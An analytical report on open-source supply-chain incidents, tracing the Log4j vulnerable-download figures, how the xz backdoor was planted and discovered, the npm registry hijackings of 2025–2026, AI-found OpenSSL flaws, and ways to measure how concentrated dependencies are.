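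According to Dark Reading's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software* (2022), 41 percent of Log4j downloads between February 4 and March 10, 2022, were of versions older than 2.15.0. The vulnerable share had fallen to 13 percent by 2024. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports the same share for 2025, with more than 42 million vulnerable downloads. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025), which uses slightly earlier data, puts the vulnerable share at 29 percent for India, 28 percent for China and 9 percent for the United States.

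SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* presents the 2024 figure as a share of active installations, but it is a share of downloads. An automated system may download the same file every time it rebuilds a program, and the three largest cloud companies account for more than 86 percent of all downloads from Maven Central. The 42 million downloads could therefore come from far fewer programs, some of which may never have run outside a test. A few wasteful build systems could also push the 13 percent figure up or down.

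Scans of finished software found fewer cases, though the figures are older. Between August and November 2023, the security company Veracode examined 38,278 applications that used Log4j, at 3,866 organizations. It found that 2.8 percent, or about 1,070 applications, had a version vulnerable to Log4Shell. The two-fifths figure in Infosecurity Magazine's headline includes applications with any known flaw in Log4j, and most of those ran the older 1.2 series, which has different critical flaws. All of these organizations had a security company scanning their software, so they were probably more careful than average.

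A vulnerable version can stay in a product without anyone deciding to keep it. Developers pin a version once and copy the build file between projects, and when Log4j comes in as a transitive dependency, teams may not see it as their responsibility. ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable* explains that old versions remain available for download because some users legitimately need, and are sometimes legally required, to be able to build older software, so removing the files could do more harm than leaving them.

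John Bambenek of the security company Netenrich said in Infosecurity Magazine's *DHS Releases Report into Log4j Vulnerabilities and Response* that anyone still vulnerable was unlikely to read the Board's report, or to be able to do much about it if they did. Most American businesses are small or medium-sized, he said, and almost never have a head of security. A small business owner could hardly be expected to ask a software supplier about a logging library.

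## The xz backdoor and the maintainer who planted it

XZ Utils is a set of open-source tools for compressing files, and its library, liblzma, lets other programs do the same. Lasse Collin designed the file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and Linux distributions came to use it for software packages and the Linux kernel. On March 29, 2024, Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, announced that the two newest versions of XZ Utils contained a backdoor. It came from the person who published the releases, who had worked on the project for more than two years under the name Jia Tan. Heartbleed and Log4Shell, by contrast, came from mistakes that contributors made in good faith and that the OpenSSL and Log4j teams overlooked.

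### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) quotes messages from the project's public mailing list. Jia Tan's first contribution, on October 29, 2021, was a settings file for text editors. More small patches followed, and they look harmless even in hindsight. Collin, who maintained xz alone, added the first of them to the code in February 2022.

On April 22, three days after Jia Tan sent another patch, someone called Jigar Kumar complained that patches spent years on the mailing list. Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's patches. In May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologized for being slow, said he had too little time for the work, and mentioned that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in the future.

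The messages became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer, since the current one had lost interest. Collin answered the next day, "I haven't lost interest but my ability to care has been fairly limited". He gave long-term mental health issues as the main reason and reminded the list that xz was an unpaid hobby project. A week later Kumar accused him of choking the project. Ens said he was sorry about Collin's health and asked why Collin did not hand one of the two versions to somebody else. On June 29, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change of maintainers was in progress.

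Kumar and Ens were probably invented. The security journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in stolen databases. The name Dennis Ens did come up again in March 2024, in a polite exchange with Collin about the speed of the Java version. Cox concludes that the pressure worked, but it may only have hurried a handover Collin was already considering, since he had suggested a bigger role for Jia Tan before the worst messages arrived.

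Nobody on the list seems to have found the complaints suspicious. Rob Mensching's *a microcosm of the interactions in open source projects* (2024) suggests why, since he considers the thread typical. Users made demands without offering help, and the attacker was the only person left who was willing to do the work.

By September 2022, Jia Tan was announcing release plans on the list, and by December 30 was adding code directly to the project's repository, the public store of its code and change history. Jia Tan's first release, version 5.4.2, came out on March 18, 2023, almost 17 months after the first patch. Two days later, Jia Tan became the contact for bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source projects automatically. The project's website moved to a GitHub address under Jia Tan's control in January 2024. In March, Collin proposed Jia Tan as joint maintainer of the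 xz code in the Linux kernel. Cox sees no sign that Collin was doing anything except tidying up.

In *xz backdoor*, Collin (2024) states that Jia Tan had access only to what the project kept on GitHub. Collin alone controlled the older tukaani.org website and the copy of the code there. He confirms that Jia Tan made and signed the release archives for the two backdoored versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Anyone who checked the digital signature on those archives would have found it valid, because a signature identifies who made a file and can't show whether that person is honest.

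### A payload in one place and its trigger in another

A compression library has to cope with damaged and unusual files, so its developers keep a collection of them for testing. Notes in the xz test folder, written before Jia Tan became involved, explained that the developers had made many of these files by hand and had no more readable source. On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added several new test files, two of which contained the backdoor's scrambled code. A reviewer who opened them would have seen meaningless bytes, as in the genuine test files.

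The hidden code was harmless until something unpacked it, and the instructions for unpacking it were not in the repository. Most distributions built xz from the release archive instead, a compressed file that the maintainer prepares for each version. Release archives usually contain extra build scripts, which the maintainer generates so that users don't have to. Jia Tan put an altered copy of one such script, build-to-host.m4, into the archive. Many projects include the ordinary version of that script, so its presence did not look suspicious.

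Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, notes that the crucial line appears in the archives for 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 but not in the project's public source. Anyone who read the whole repository would therefore have missed the trigger. Reproducible builds are meant to close part of this gap between published source and finished software. The repository did contain the payload, as Red Hat's advisory makes clear. TechTarget's *XZ backdoor discovery reveals Linux supply chain attack* quotes that advisory but goes too far in reporting that the repository held no malicious code at all.

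The script unpacked the payload only when the build was for Linux on the common x86-64 type of processor and used the GNU compiler and linker. The build also had to be part of making a Debian or RPM package, the formats that Debian, Fedora and their relatives use. If any check failed, the script stopped and the library was built without the payload. Freund suspects that the package check was meant to hinder investigators. A programmer who heard a rumour about xz and compiled the archive on her own laptop would probably have got a harmless library.

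### How a compression library got into the login server

The attacker wanted to reach sshd, the part of OpenSSH that accepts remote logins. OpenSSH does not use xz. But Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and several other distributions modify sshd so that it can notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, once it is ready for connections. They did this by linking sshd to a library called libsystemd. That library has functions for many other jobs as well, and some of them needed liblzma. So each time sshd started on one of these systems, it loaded three pieces of software:

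sshd → libsystemd → liblzma

The compression library xz became part of some distributions' login servers without anyone intending it. Packagers had modified OpenSSH's server, sshd, to send a short status message using systemd's library, and systemd's developers needed compression for something else. A security reviewer who listed OpenSSH's dependencies from its own source code would not have found xz, because only the modified versions depended on it. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS did not modify sshd in this way, so xz did not reach their login servers this way.

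An accidental flaw in liblzma would probably not have endangered sshd, which never used the library to compress anything. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested Python packages by checking whether a program's own code can reach the vulnerable function, and that test would have classed sshd as safe. But the backdoor needed no such call, because it ran as soon as sshd loaded the library. All the libraries in a running program share its memory, so code in one of them can change what the others do.

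The backdoor got this early start from a legitimate feature. Computers differ in which instructions they support, so a library may contain several versions of the same function and choose the fastest one when the program starts. On Linux, it can do this with an indirect function, or ifunc. In June 2023, a contributor named Hans Jansen, whose only other trace online is promoting the backdoored release, sent patches that used ifunc for xz's error-checking code. Two weeks later, Jia Tan switched ifunc off in the builds that OSS-Fuzz tested, saying it clashed with a memory-checking tool. Such clashes do happen, and the request raised no alarm. The backdoor later replaced the routines that choose between the versions with its own.

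Those routines first checked that the program was /usr/sbin/sshd and looked for signs that somebody was examining it. In one check, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the backdoor stopped if the first instruction of a function had changed, because a debugger may overwrite that instruction to pause the program there. If the checks passed, the backdoor waited until sshd looked up RSA_public_decrypt, a function for checking a visitor's login key, and substituted the address of its own code. From then on, when a visitor tried to log in with such a key, the visitor's data passed through the backdoor before sshd decided whether to let the visitor in.

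Normal visitors noticed nothing, because the backdoor passed their requests on to the real function. The attacker could send a hidden command along with proof of holding a particular private key, and the backdoor would check the proof and run the command without a login. The backdoor contained only the matching public key, which can confirm such a proof but can't produce one, so analyzing the library did not let anyone else use the backdoor. Researchers who built a demonstration had to replace the key with their own. By contrast, anyone who read about Heartbleed or Log4Shell could try to exploit them.

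On February 29, five days after Jia Tan released version 5.6.0, a programmer proposed a change that would stop libsystemd from loading liblzma automatically. The backdoor relied on this loading to reach sshd. The systemd team accepted the change on March 5. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, speculated that the attacker had hurried because of it. The proposal came too late to explain the release date, though systemd developers had mentioned the idea in late January. OpenSSH's developers have since written the notification into sshd themselves, so distributions no longer need libsystemd for it.

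### Freund's discovery

Freund works on PostgreSQL, an open-source database. According to *How the XZ backdoor works* (Alden, 2024), Freund was measuring the speed of very small operations when he noticed that failed SSH logins were using a lot of processor time. He was running Debian's unstable version, where new packages arrive first. A refused login took 0.299 seconds with the old liblzma and 0.807 seconds with the new one. Most of the extra half second came from the backdoor searching through lists of function names in memory.

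He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Users of Red Hat's distributions had been reporting such errors since March 4. The injected code was written for a different memory layout, and in some configurations it crashed. On March 8, Jia Tan published a fake fix as a distraction. The next day, Jia Tan made the real fix by replacing the two test files, saying that the originals contained random data that nobody could reproduce. Version 5.6.1, released the same day, contained the repaired backdoor.

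Freund first thought that somebody had tampered with Debian's package, but he traced the code to the xz project's own archives. The slowdown disappeared when he started sshd from a terminal, because the backdoor stayed inactive if it detected one. He reproduced the slowdown by clearing the settings that revealed the terminal. He would usually have reported the problem to the maintainers, but he thought that the person who had committed the code was either directly involved or the victim of a severe break-in. He considered a break-in less likely, since the same person had been discussing the "fixes" on several mailing lists.

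On March 28, Freund privately warned Debian and a mailing list where distributions share security problems. He published his findings the next day, with a script by Vegard Nossum that helped administrators recognize an affected system. He stressed that he was not a security researcher and had not worked out exactly what the injected code checked before allowing access, but he advised people to upgrade at once.

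### Which distributions shipped the backdoor

Debian added version 5.6.0 to its unstable branch on February 26, two days after the release, and to its testing branch on March 5. Jia Tan began emailing a Fedora developer on February 27 to get the new version into Fedora 40. On March 25, Hans Jansen asked Debian to move to 5.6.1, and comments under several other unknown names supported the request. Debian made the move two days later. Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to take the same version on March 28, the day Freund gave his private warning.

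The backdoor affected Debian's testing, unstable and experimental versions. Fedora shipped it in Rawhide, its development version, and in the Fedora 40 beta. TechTarget also lists openSUSE's Tumbleweed and MicroOS as affected between March 7 and 28, and Kali Linux, a distribution for security testing, between March 26 and 28. Red Hat Enterprise Linux, SUSE Linux Enterprise, openSUSE Leap, Amazon Linux and Ubuntu were not compromised. Companies tend to run their servers on distributions like these, which adopt new versions slowly.

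Arch Linux is also on the list of affected distributions, because its installation files and container images included the new releases. But Arch uses neither Debian nor RPM packages, so the script should have stopped without injecting anything, and its sshd didn't link to liblzma anyway.

Debian went back to an older version of xz on March 28, numbering the package "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1". Two days later it stopped building packages while it reinstalled its build machines, apparently in case the backdoor had spread to them. Nobody could tell how many organizations had downloaded the affected versions, or whether the attacker had broken into any of them. GitHub suspended the accounts of both maintainers. It restored Collin's on April 2, and he published clean releases on May 29.

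The three incidents compare as follows:

| | Heartbleed | Log4Shell | xz backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident or intent | Accident: a missing length check | Accident: a feature that worked as designed, with a danger its developers had not foreseen | Intent: planted by a maintainer |
| Time undetected | About two years | About eight years | About five weeks after the first affected release |
| Reach | An estimated 24 to 55 percent of HTTPS sites in the top million | About 17,000 packages in Maven Central, or 4 percent | Mostly development and test versions of a few Linux distributions |
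| Means of discovery | Separate finds by security researchers at Google and Codenomicon | Report by an engineer at Alibaba | A developer investigating slow logins |

The figures for reach count different things, so they give only a rough ranking. Anyone could attack a website in the Heartbleed column, while a package in the Log4Shell column may never have logged text from an untrusted source. Red Hat's advisory gave the xz backdoor a severity score of 10, the same as Log4Shell. That score measures what an attacker could do to an affected machine. It doesn't account for how few machines were affected, or for the fact that only someone with a particular key could use the backdoor.

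### What is known about Jia Tan

No public evidence identifies Jia Tan, and Alden calls the name a probable alias for one or more unknown people. A patient individual could have done everything in the public record, though the length of the campaign and the number of supporting accounts have led to guesses that a government was behind it.

Some people looked for clues in the dates and time zones attached to Jia Tan's changes. These are weak evidence, since anyone can set a computer to another time zone, and ordinary commands in Git, the program that records the changes, can alter the dates. Jia Tan also sometimes entered work in Collin's name, with Collin's agreement. People can also misread the timestamps. In the thread that includes Bachmeyer (2024), *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, the programmer Alejandro Colomar reports that Bachmeyer's script revealed a mistake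 in Colomar's own reading of them.

The attacker may have had further plans. On February 28, 2024, Jia Tan added a stray full stop to a test program that checks whether the computer supports Landlock, a Linux feature for limiting which files a program can touch. The test then always failed, so xz would be built without that protection. This affected the xz command but not sshd, and its purpose is still unclear. In 2021, Jia Tan had also persuaded the maintainers of libarchive, another open-source library, to replace some code with a less safe version. They reversed the change after the xz backdoor was discovered, though it did not seem to be exploitable.

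*Beneath the Mask* (2025) looks for patterns in Jia Tan's work on other projects. It models GitHub contributions as a network of people and projects, uses graph theory to find unusual behaviour, and reports that this method efficiently picks out anomalies in the account's activity. The account was already notorious when the paper appeared. To use such a method on newcomers, a project would need to know how many honest volunteers it also flags, since many start with small patches to several projects.

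### Images that still contain the backdoor

Many developers distribute software as a container image, a file that holds a program and the parts of an operating system it needs. They often start from somebody else's image and add their own software. In August 2025, the security company Binarly found that 12 Debian images with the backdoor were still available on Docker Hub, the main public collection of container images. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) lists ten of them under names that include the date March 11, 2024, more than two weeks before Freund announced the backdoor.

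Binarly then searched for images that others had built on those 12, which brought the total to more than 35. In four cases the infected image was the latest one available. The true total is probably higher. Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories and no index of which images derive from which, so the researchers listed likely candidates by hand. They searched only for images built on the Debian ones and did not look for further images built on those.

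Binarly asked Debian to remove the images, but they stayed up. According to Particle.news' *Docker Hub Retains 35 Container Images Harboring XZ-Utils Backdoor*, Debian's maintainers regard them as historical records that attackers are unlikely to exploit. An attack would require a container that runs sshd, a network connection to it, and the private key. Binarly, which sells tools for finding malicious code, accepts that these requirements limit the danger but still objects to leaving a working backdoor where anyone can download it and build on it.

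## Whether surviving these cases shows resilience or luck

Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor could each have done far more damage than anyone has documented. Some people who work on open-source software credit open source's ability to find and repair flaws, while others think the internet was lucky. Which explanation is right affects how much damage to expect from undiscovered flaws and backdoors.

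### The hospital records stolen in 2014

At least one of these flaws probably did serious harm. On August 18, 2014, the American hospital group Community Health Systems disclosed that attackers had stolen the records of about 4.5 million patients. The next day, Kennedy (2014) reported in *CHS Hacked via Heartbleed Vulnerability* that the attackers had used Heartbleed to read login details from the memory of a Juniper device, logged in to the company's private network, and worked their way to a database of patient records. Juniper had received no advance warning of the flaw, and Kennedy considers the days before its patch the most dangerous.

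Kennedy, who ran the security company TrustedSec, relied on an anonymous source close to the investigation. Finkle and Kurane (2014), in *hospital breach biggest yet to exploit Heartbleed bug*, reported for Reuters that multiple sources had confirmed the account, but they were also quoting Kennedy. eWeek's *Heartbleed May Be to Blame for Chinese Health Care Hack* (2014) notes that neither the hospital group nor FireEye, its security partner, had said how the attackers got in. Unit 42's *Examining the CHS Breach and Heartbleed Exploitation* also calls for more facts. The account is plausible but unconfirmed. Since OpenSSL did not log heartbeat messages, other victims may never have learned how they lost their data.

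### The case for resilience

People who see resilience point to the speed of the response. The 500 most popular websites were safe from Heartbleed within 48 hours, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers had exploited Log4Shell less than many experts had predicted. *Open source hack of GitHub* (Anthracite, 2024) reposts a Politico newsletter in which the security researcher Marc Rogers credits an "angry mob of nerds" with removing the malicious xz code within 24 hours. In the same newsletter, Anjana Rajan, the White House's assistant national cyber director, calls the episode "open source's principles at work".

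Rogers's figure of 24 hours is about right for the distributions, which quickly went back to older versions of xz, but Collin did not publish clean releases until two months later. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* argues that GitHub protected nobody by blocking access to the xz repository, and made the attack harder to analyse.

The other main argument is that a stranger could inspect the code. A co-founder of Tidelift, which pays open-source maintainers, thinks someone who joined a software company and planted a similar backdoor in its private code would have been much less likely to get caught before it did damage. Three of the five open-source specialists questioned for DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024) made the same comparison. Tobie Langel, a board member of the OpenJS Foundation, said Freund could not have investigated xz as he did if it had been proprietary.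 Christopher Robinson of Intel mentioned SolarWinds, whose closed-source product attackers had used to spread a backdoor. Aeva Black of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that, compared with proprietary software, the open code had let an outsider detect the backdoor before it was widely deployed.

This comparison is only partly right. Freund first noticed how much processor time a compiled program was using, which he could also have measured in closed software. He needed the public files to trace the problem to its source and prove it to others. But anyone who read only the xz repository would have missed the trigger, which was in the release archives. Openness also helped the attacker, who became a maintainer without meeting anyone. Robinson notes that companies can run background checks on employees, while open-source developers could not afford such checks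 and would not accept them.

### The case for luck

The security writer Bruce Schneier is the best-known advocate of the opposite view. Schneier (2024), in *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened*, argues that the internet depends on countless obscure libraries whose unpaid maintainers are vulnerable to pressure, and that it escaped catastrophe only because a volunteer found the backdoor by accident. He grants that Freund could find it because the code was open. Freund's own account, posted as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, supports the point about chance. After listing the steps that led him to the backdoor, he added, "Really required a lot of coincidences."

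Black's agency, CISA, accepts both arguments. Its *Lessons from XZ Utils* credits the openness of the code for the discovery and then warns, "Next time, we may not be as lucky." Stewart Scott of the Atlantic Council, whom DFRLab also questioned, worried that defenders keep relying on single analysts, like a football team that needs outstanding individual performances to win. He acknowledged that this impression might be selection bias, since a lone analyst makes a good news story.

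Schneier probably exaggerates how close the disaster was. He writes that the backdoor would have been part of Debian and Red Hat Linux within a few weeks. Robinson describes a slower spread, in which community distributions would have adopted the package before enterprise ones. Someone else might have found the backdoor in the meantime. Red Hat users had been reporting the memory errors since early March, and systemd's developers had already accepted a change that would have cut the backdoor off from sshd. But Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years and Log4Shell for eight.

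According to LWN, luck played a large part in the xz case, but free-software developers are also used to investigating odd behaviour and have the tools and source code to do it. This seems the best reading of the case, though it doesn't show how often such an investigation would succeed.

### Backdoors that nobody found

The public record contains only the backdoors that somebody caught. In *XZ Utils Backdoor*, Schneier writes that he does not believe the xz backdoor was the only attempt to compromise important software this way, and thinks others have succeeded. He has no example of a success, but this is weak evidence against him, because a successful backdoor would stay hidden.

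A small calculation shows how little one discovery can settle. Suppose that attackers have planted just one such backdoor and that defenders had a 90 percent chance of finding it. The probability of exactly one discovery is then 0.9. Now suppose that attackers have planted ten and that defenders had only a 10 percent chance of finding each. They could find any one of the ten, but they have to miss the other nine, so the probability of exactly one discovery is

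10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

One discovery is therefore only 2.3 times as likely with good defences and a single backdoor as with poor defences and ten. Someone who first thought the two situations equally likely should now give the first a probability of 70 percent and the second, in which nine backdoors are still in place, 30 percent. With a hundred backdoors and a 1 percent chance of finding each, the probability of exactly one discovery is 0.37, almost the same as with ten, so the xz discovery is practically no help in distinguishing nine missed backdoors from ninety-nine.

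These numbers are only illustrations. How defenders found the backdoor is also evidence of how likely they are to detect others. If a routine check had caught it, that check would probably catch similar ones. A discovery that needed several coincidences fits better with a low chance of detection.

There is also some direct evidence of other attempts. Langel called xz the first deliberate and nearly successful attempt of its kind. Scott disagreed, saying that overworked owners had previously handed projects to attackers who simply asked for them. Black reported that two open-source foundations had noticed similar approaches to a few other projects after xz. Scott suspected that analysts were now looking for such approaches, and that xz had not inspired new attackers.

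Another possible reason so few such backdoors are known, according to LWN, is that attackers have found enough accidental flaws to exploit and had no need to spend years planting a backdoor. LWN admits this explanation may be wishful thinking, but if it is right, safer code would push some attackers towards backdoors.

### Money for maintainers

After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, the industry fund that paid for OpenSSL's two full-time developers. The money went to a project that a flaw had just made famous. Eight years after Heartbleed, Collin still described xz as an unpaid hobby, although many people depended on it, most of whom had never heard of it.

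Reformers have kept asking for wider support. CISA wants companies that profit from open-source software to contribute money or developers' time. Langel recommends expanding the experiments that Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund finances. Fiona Krakenbürger, who co-founded the fund, agrees that maintainers need pay but warns that money won't solve everything. Schneier doubts that companies will pay voluntarily. He writes that large technology companies pledged $30 million after Log4Shell and never delivered it, and that the government can force them to contribute.

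Two paid developers are a clear gain for a project that had one full-time employee. But neither CISA nor Schneier compares funded projects with unfunded ones, so their case for wider funding rests on the plausible idea that less tired people make fewer mistakes. LWN's article on xz reasonably objects that paid, well-rested maintainers also welcome outside help, so a patient attacker could still win their trust.

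### Registry attacks in 2025 and 2026

Later attackers moved faster than Jia Tan by stealing trusted maintainers' accounts and publishing malicious versions of their packages within hours. These attacks provided many more tests of how quickly defenders could react.

On September 8, 2025, an attacker took over the npm account of Josh Junon, whose packages include Debug and Chalk. Junon had received a convincing email about resetting his two-factor authentication, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source Community Thwarts Massive npm Supply Chain Attack*. When a website visitor sent cryptocurrency, the malicious code replaced the recipient's address with the attacker's.

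Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) found at least one of the targeted packages in 99 percent of the cloud environments the security company had data on. The malicious versions were available for about two hours and reached at least 10 percent of those environments in that time. Yet the attacker stole only about 5 cents in ether and $20 in another cryptocurrency, according to a Security Alliance estimate quoted in TheJH's *all to steal a couple dollars* (2025).

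Infosecurity Magazine presented this as a disaster averted in record time. The response was fast, but the malicious code still reached a tenth of cloud environments in two hours. Losses stayed small partly because the code targeted only cryptocurrency payments. Wiz thinks the main harm was the time companies spent making sure they were safe.

A more ambitious attack, the Shai-Hulud worm, also appeared that September. Its malicious packages searched developers' computers for login credentials and used them to publish more malicious packages under the victims' names (Wiz, 2026). It spread through more than 100 packages this way. Removing one package does not stop such a worm, because it may already have stolen the credentials for others.

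On March 31, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, an npm package for sending web requests. *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (Willison, 2026) puts its downloads at 101 million a week. Both versions added a new dependency called plain-crypto-js, which installed a program that let the attacker control the victim's computer remotely. According to the maintainer's post-mortem, as reported in VPNCentral's *Axios npm compromise traced to targeted social engineering attack, maintainer says*, the first version appeared at 00:21 UTC and the second at about 01:00. npm removed both at 03:15, just under three hours after the first appeared. At its average rate, axios would have been downloaded about 1.7 million times in that period, though projects that had pinned an older version were not at risk.

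The response could have been faster. The attacker also controlled the lead maintainer's GitHub account and, according to Datadog Security Labs, used it to delete two warnings posted by members of the public. Another maintainer tried to help but could not shut out the hijacked account because it had higher permissions than his.

Registries had already introduced a defence called trusted publishing, which lets a project release packages through an approved automated process instead of with a password-like token. Willison reported that the axios team had not yet adopted it, while the security company Invicti writes that genuine axios releases already used it and that the attacker bypassed it with a stolen token. In both accounts, npm still accepted a release made with a token. Trusted publishing can therefore protect a package only if the registry rejects tokens for it. Even that might not have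 been enough here, because an attacker with access to the lead maintainer's computer could perhaps have started the approved process too. According to the post-mortem quoted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), the attacker gained that access after a deception that included a fake Slack workspace and a Teams meeting.

Microsoft (2026) linked the attack to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean group. SC Media's *Amazon attributes axios, debug, chalk NPM attacks to DPRK's Sapphire Sleet* reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, attributes the Debug and Chalk attack to the same group with medium confidence. If the same group carried out both attacks, its quick defeat in September did not deter it, and it returned with a more dangerous program.

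A different group, TeamPCP, ran a longer campaign in the first half of 2026. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* describes how the group used credentials from one victim to reach the next. In May, it attacked AntV, a family of charting packages, taking over maintainers' accounts and releasing malicious versions of hundreds of packages. Some of its later malware erased data when the victim cancelled a stolen token, which is the normal first step in cleaning up. TeamPCP also published the source code of the Shai-Hulud worm on May 12, and other attackers were using modified versions within days.

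### What a short removal time can show

The removal times are good evidence that defenders now catch conspicuous attacks on popular packages quickly. In *Well-architected best practices for software supply chain security*, AWS credits quick detection by its own team and others with reducing the impact of several attacks. Wiz also reports that malicious packages are now available for less time than before. Both companies sell security services, but the quick removal of the Debug, Chalk and axios releases fits their claim.

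Wiz recommends that companies not install packages less than 24 hours old. A bicycle shop that followed this advice would have avoided the malicious releases of Debug, Chalk and axios. Unless it made an exception for urgent fixes, it would also have waited a day for the repair to Log4j while attackers were already scanning for the flaw. The delay would not have helped with xz, whose backdoored release had been public for about five weeks when Freund announced his discovery.

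Removing a package also does not undo what it did while people were installing it. Wiz saw attackers using access tokens several weeks after they were stolen in May, and it believes these attackers belonged to different groups from the thieves. The axios attack reached more of Wiz's customers than any single TeamPCP operation but led to limited further activity. The malware in that attack had no automatic way to steal data or spread. Much of the difference in harm therefore came from the attackers' choices, and defenders cannot count on the next group to make the same choices as the axios attackers.

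Faster removal did not make attacks rarer either. Supply-chain attacks rose from about 10 percent of the significant incidents that Wiz reported to customers in the second half of 2025 to 25 percent in the first half of 2026. The total number of incidents also rose by 60 percent, so these shares imply roughly four times as many supply-chain attacks. This estimate is inexact because Wiz decides which incidents count as significant.

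Removal times have the same selection problem, because they can be measured only for packages that someone has recognized as malicious. PolinRider, a campaign linked to North Korea, suggests what a list of quick removals can leave out. The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) reports that it may have begun as early as February 2025, and researchers were still uncovering parts of it in November 2026. The security company SafeDep found one of its programs, which fetched instructions from transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, in 375 public repositories belonging to 260 accounts. SafeDep found no evidence that this program had spread through npm or PyPI, so the fast removals at those registries would not have affected it.

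The number of repositories is a poor guide to the harm, since many public repositories have hardly any users. The number of malicious npm packages that AWS found in one campaign, more than 150,000, is also a poor guide, because their publishers were farming cryptocurrency tokens, not trying to sabotage software that others relied on. Axios, a single package, probably put far more computers at risk.

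### Flaws that AI found in OpenSSL

Better search methods can reveal some of the flaws that earlier reviewers missed. On January 27, 2026, OpenSSL published fixes for 12 previously unknown flaws, and the security company AISLE says its AI system found all of them. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes the company's claim to have found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with 2025 CVE identifiers. He agrees with AISLE that this is what successful AI security research looks like.

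OpenSSL's records support at least part of the claim. *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits two AISLE researchers with finding a moderately serious flaw in how the library checked certain password-protected files. It also credits someone from outside the company, so AISLE did not find every flaw alone.

Some of the OpenSSL flaws dated back to 1998, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*. They had survived the scrutiny that followed Heartbleed, which is evidence against the idea that enough people reading public code will find every serious mistake. But these flaws were accidental and lay in the source code. A tool that finds them might not find a deliberate backdoor like the one in xz, where the attacker kept the trigger out of the repository.

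Defenders benefited first in this case. AISLE began analysing OpenSSL in August 2025 and reported the flaws privately, and the project had fixes ready when it announced them. An attacker with a similar tool could have found the same flaws and kept them secret. Two people can find the same mistake, as happened with Heartbleed, and an outsider shared the credit for one of the OpenSSL flaws.

Attackers can then study the published repairs and try to exploit the flaws before everyone else installs the updates. Wiz reported about twice as many new vulnerabilities to its customers in the first half of 2026 as in the previous half-year, and says the increase is consistent with greater use of AI to find flaws and turn them into attacks. A large website that updates within hours will probably benefit from the extra discoveries, but the owner of a printer that never receives updates may be worse off,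 because each published repair gives attackers another flaw to try on it.

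## Measuring concentration in software and in open models

The figures for the reach of Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz are hard to compare with each other, and harder still to compare with figures for AI models. The same measures can apply to software packages and models because both form a graph, in which each package or model is a point with arrows to whatever it builds on.

### Six products and three libraries

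Suppose six firms each sell one software product to bicycle shops, and the products share three libraries. Products 1, 2, 3 and 4 use a payment module. Products 4, 5 and 6 use a reporting package. The payment module and the reporting package both need a decoding library, which none of the six products uses directly.

The simplest measure is a library's number of direct dependents, the packages that list it as a dependency. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, also define a package's reach as the set of all packages that depend on it directly or through others. The decoding library reaches the two other libraries and, through them, all six products.

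| Library | Direct dependents | Reach | Share of total reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment module | 4 | 4 | 4/15 |
| Reporting package | 3 | 3 | 3/15 |
| Decoding library | 2 | 8 | 8/15 |

The decoding library has the fewest direct users but the greatest reach. The compression library xz was similar, since it reached login servers only through another library.

Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain below a product. Here it is 2 for every product, because each chain runs from the product to a library it uses and then to the decoding library. Log4j was typically five levels down.

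A maintainer's reach is the combined reach of all the packages she can release. Say Ana maintains the payment module and the reporting package, and Ben maintains only the decoding library. Ana reaches six packages, because product 4 uses both of her libraries but counts once, and Ben reaches eight. An attacker who could steal only one account would therefore reach more packages with Ben's, although Ana has more libraries and more direct users.

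The graph also shows how many packages each product's users have to trust. Product 4 needs all three libraries, and each of the other products needs two. An average doesn't show these differences. Zimmermann and colleagues draw two graphs of six packages, each with an average reach of 0.83. In one, five packages depend on a single popular package. In the other, no package reaches more than three others, but the users of one package have to trust three.

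Economists measure how unevenly firms divide a market with the Herfindahl index, which works for components too. It adds up the squares of the shares:

C = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For the shares of reach in the table, C is (4/15)² + (3/15)² + (8/15)², or about 0.40. Three equal shares would give 0.33, and one library with all the reach would give 1. Dividing 1 by C gives the number of equally important libraries that would produce the same C, here about two and a half. If the shares are calculated from direct dependents instead, C is 0.36. C barely changes even though the decoding library drops from first place to last, so it measures how uneven the shares are but doesn't identify which library needs attention.

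### Two counts of npm

Zimmermann and colleagues applied these measures to npm, the JavaScript registry, using records up to April 2018, when it had 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers. The average package had 2.8 direct dependencies, up from 1.3 in 2011, but someone who installed it had to trust about 80 other packages and 40 maintainers. The five packages with the greatest reach were each a direct or indirect dependency of between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or 20 to 25 percent of the registry.

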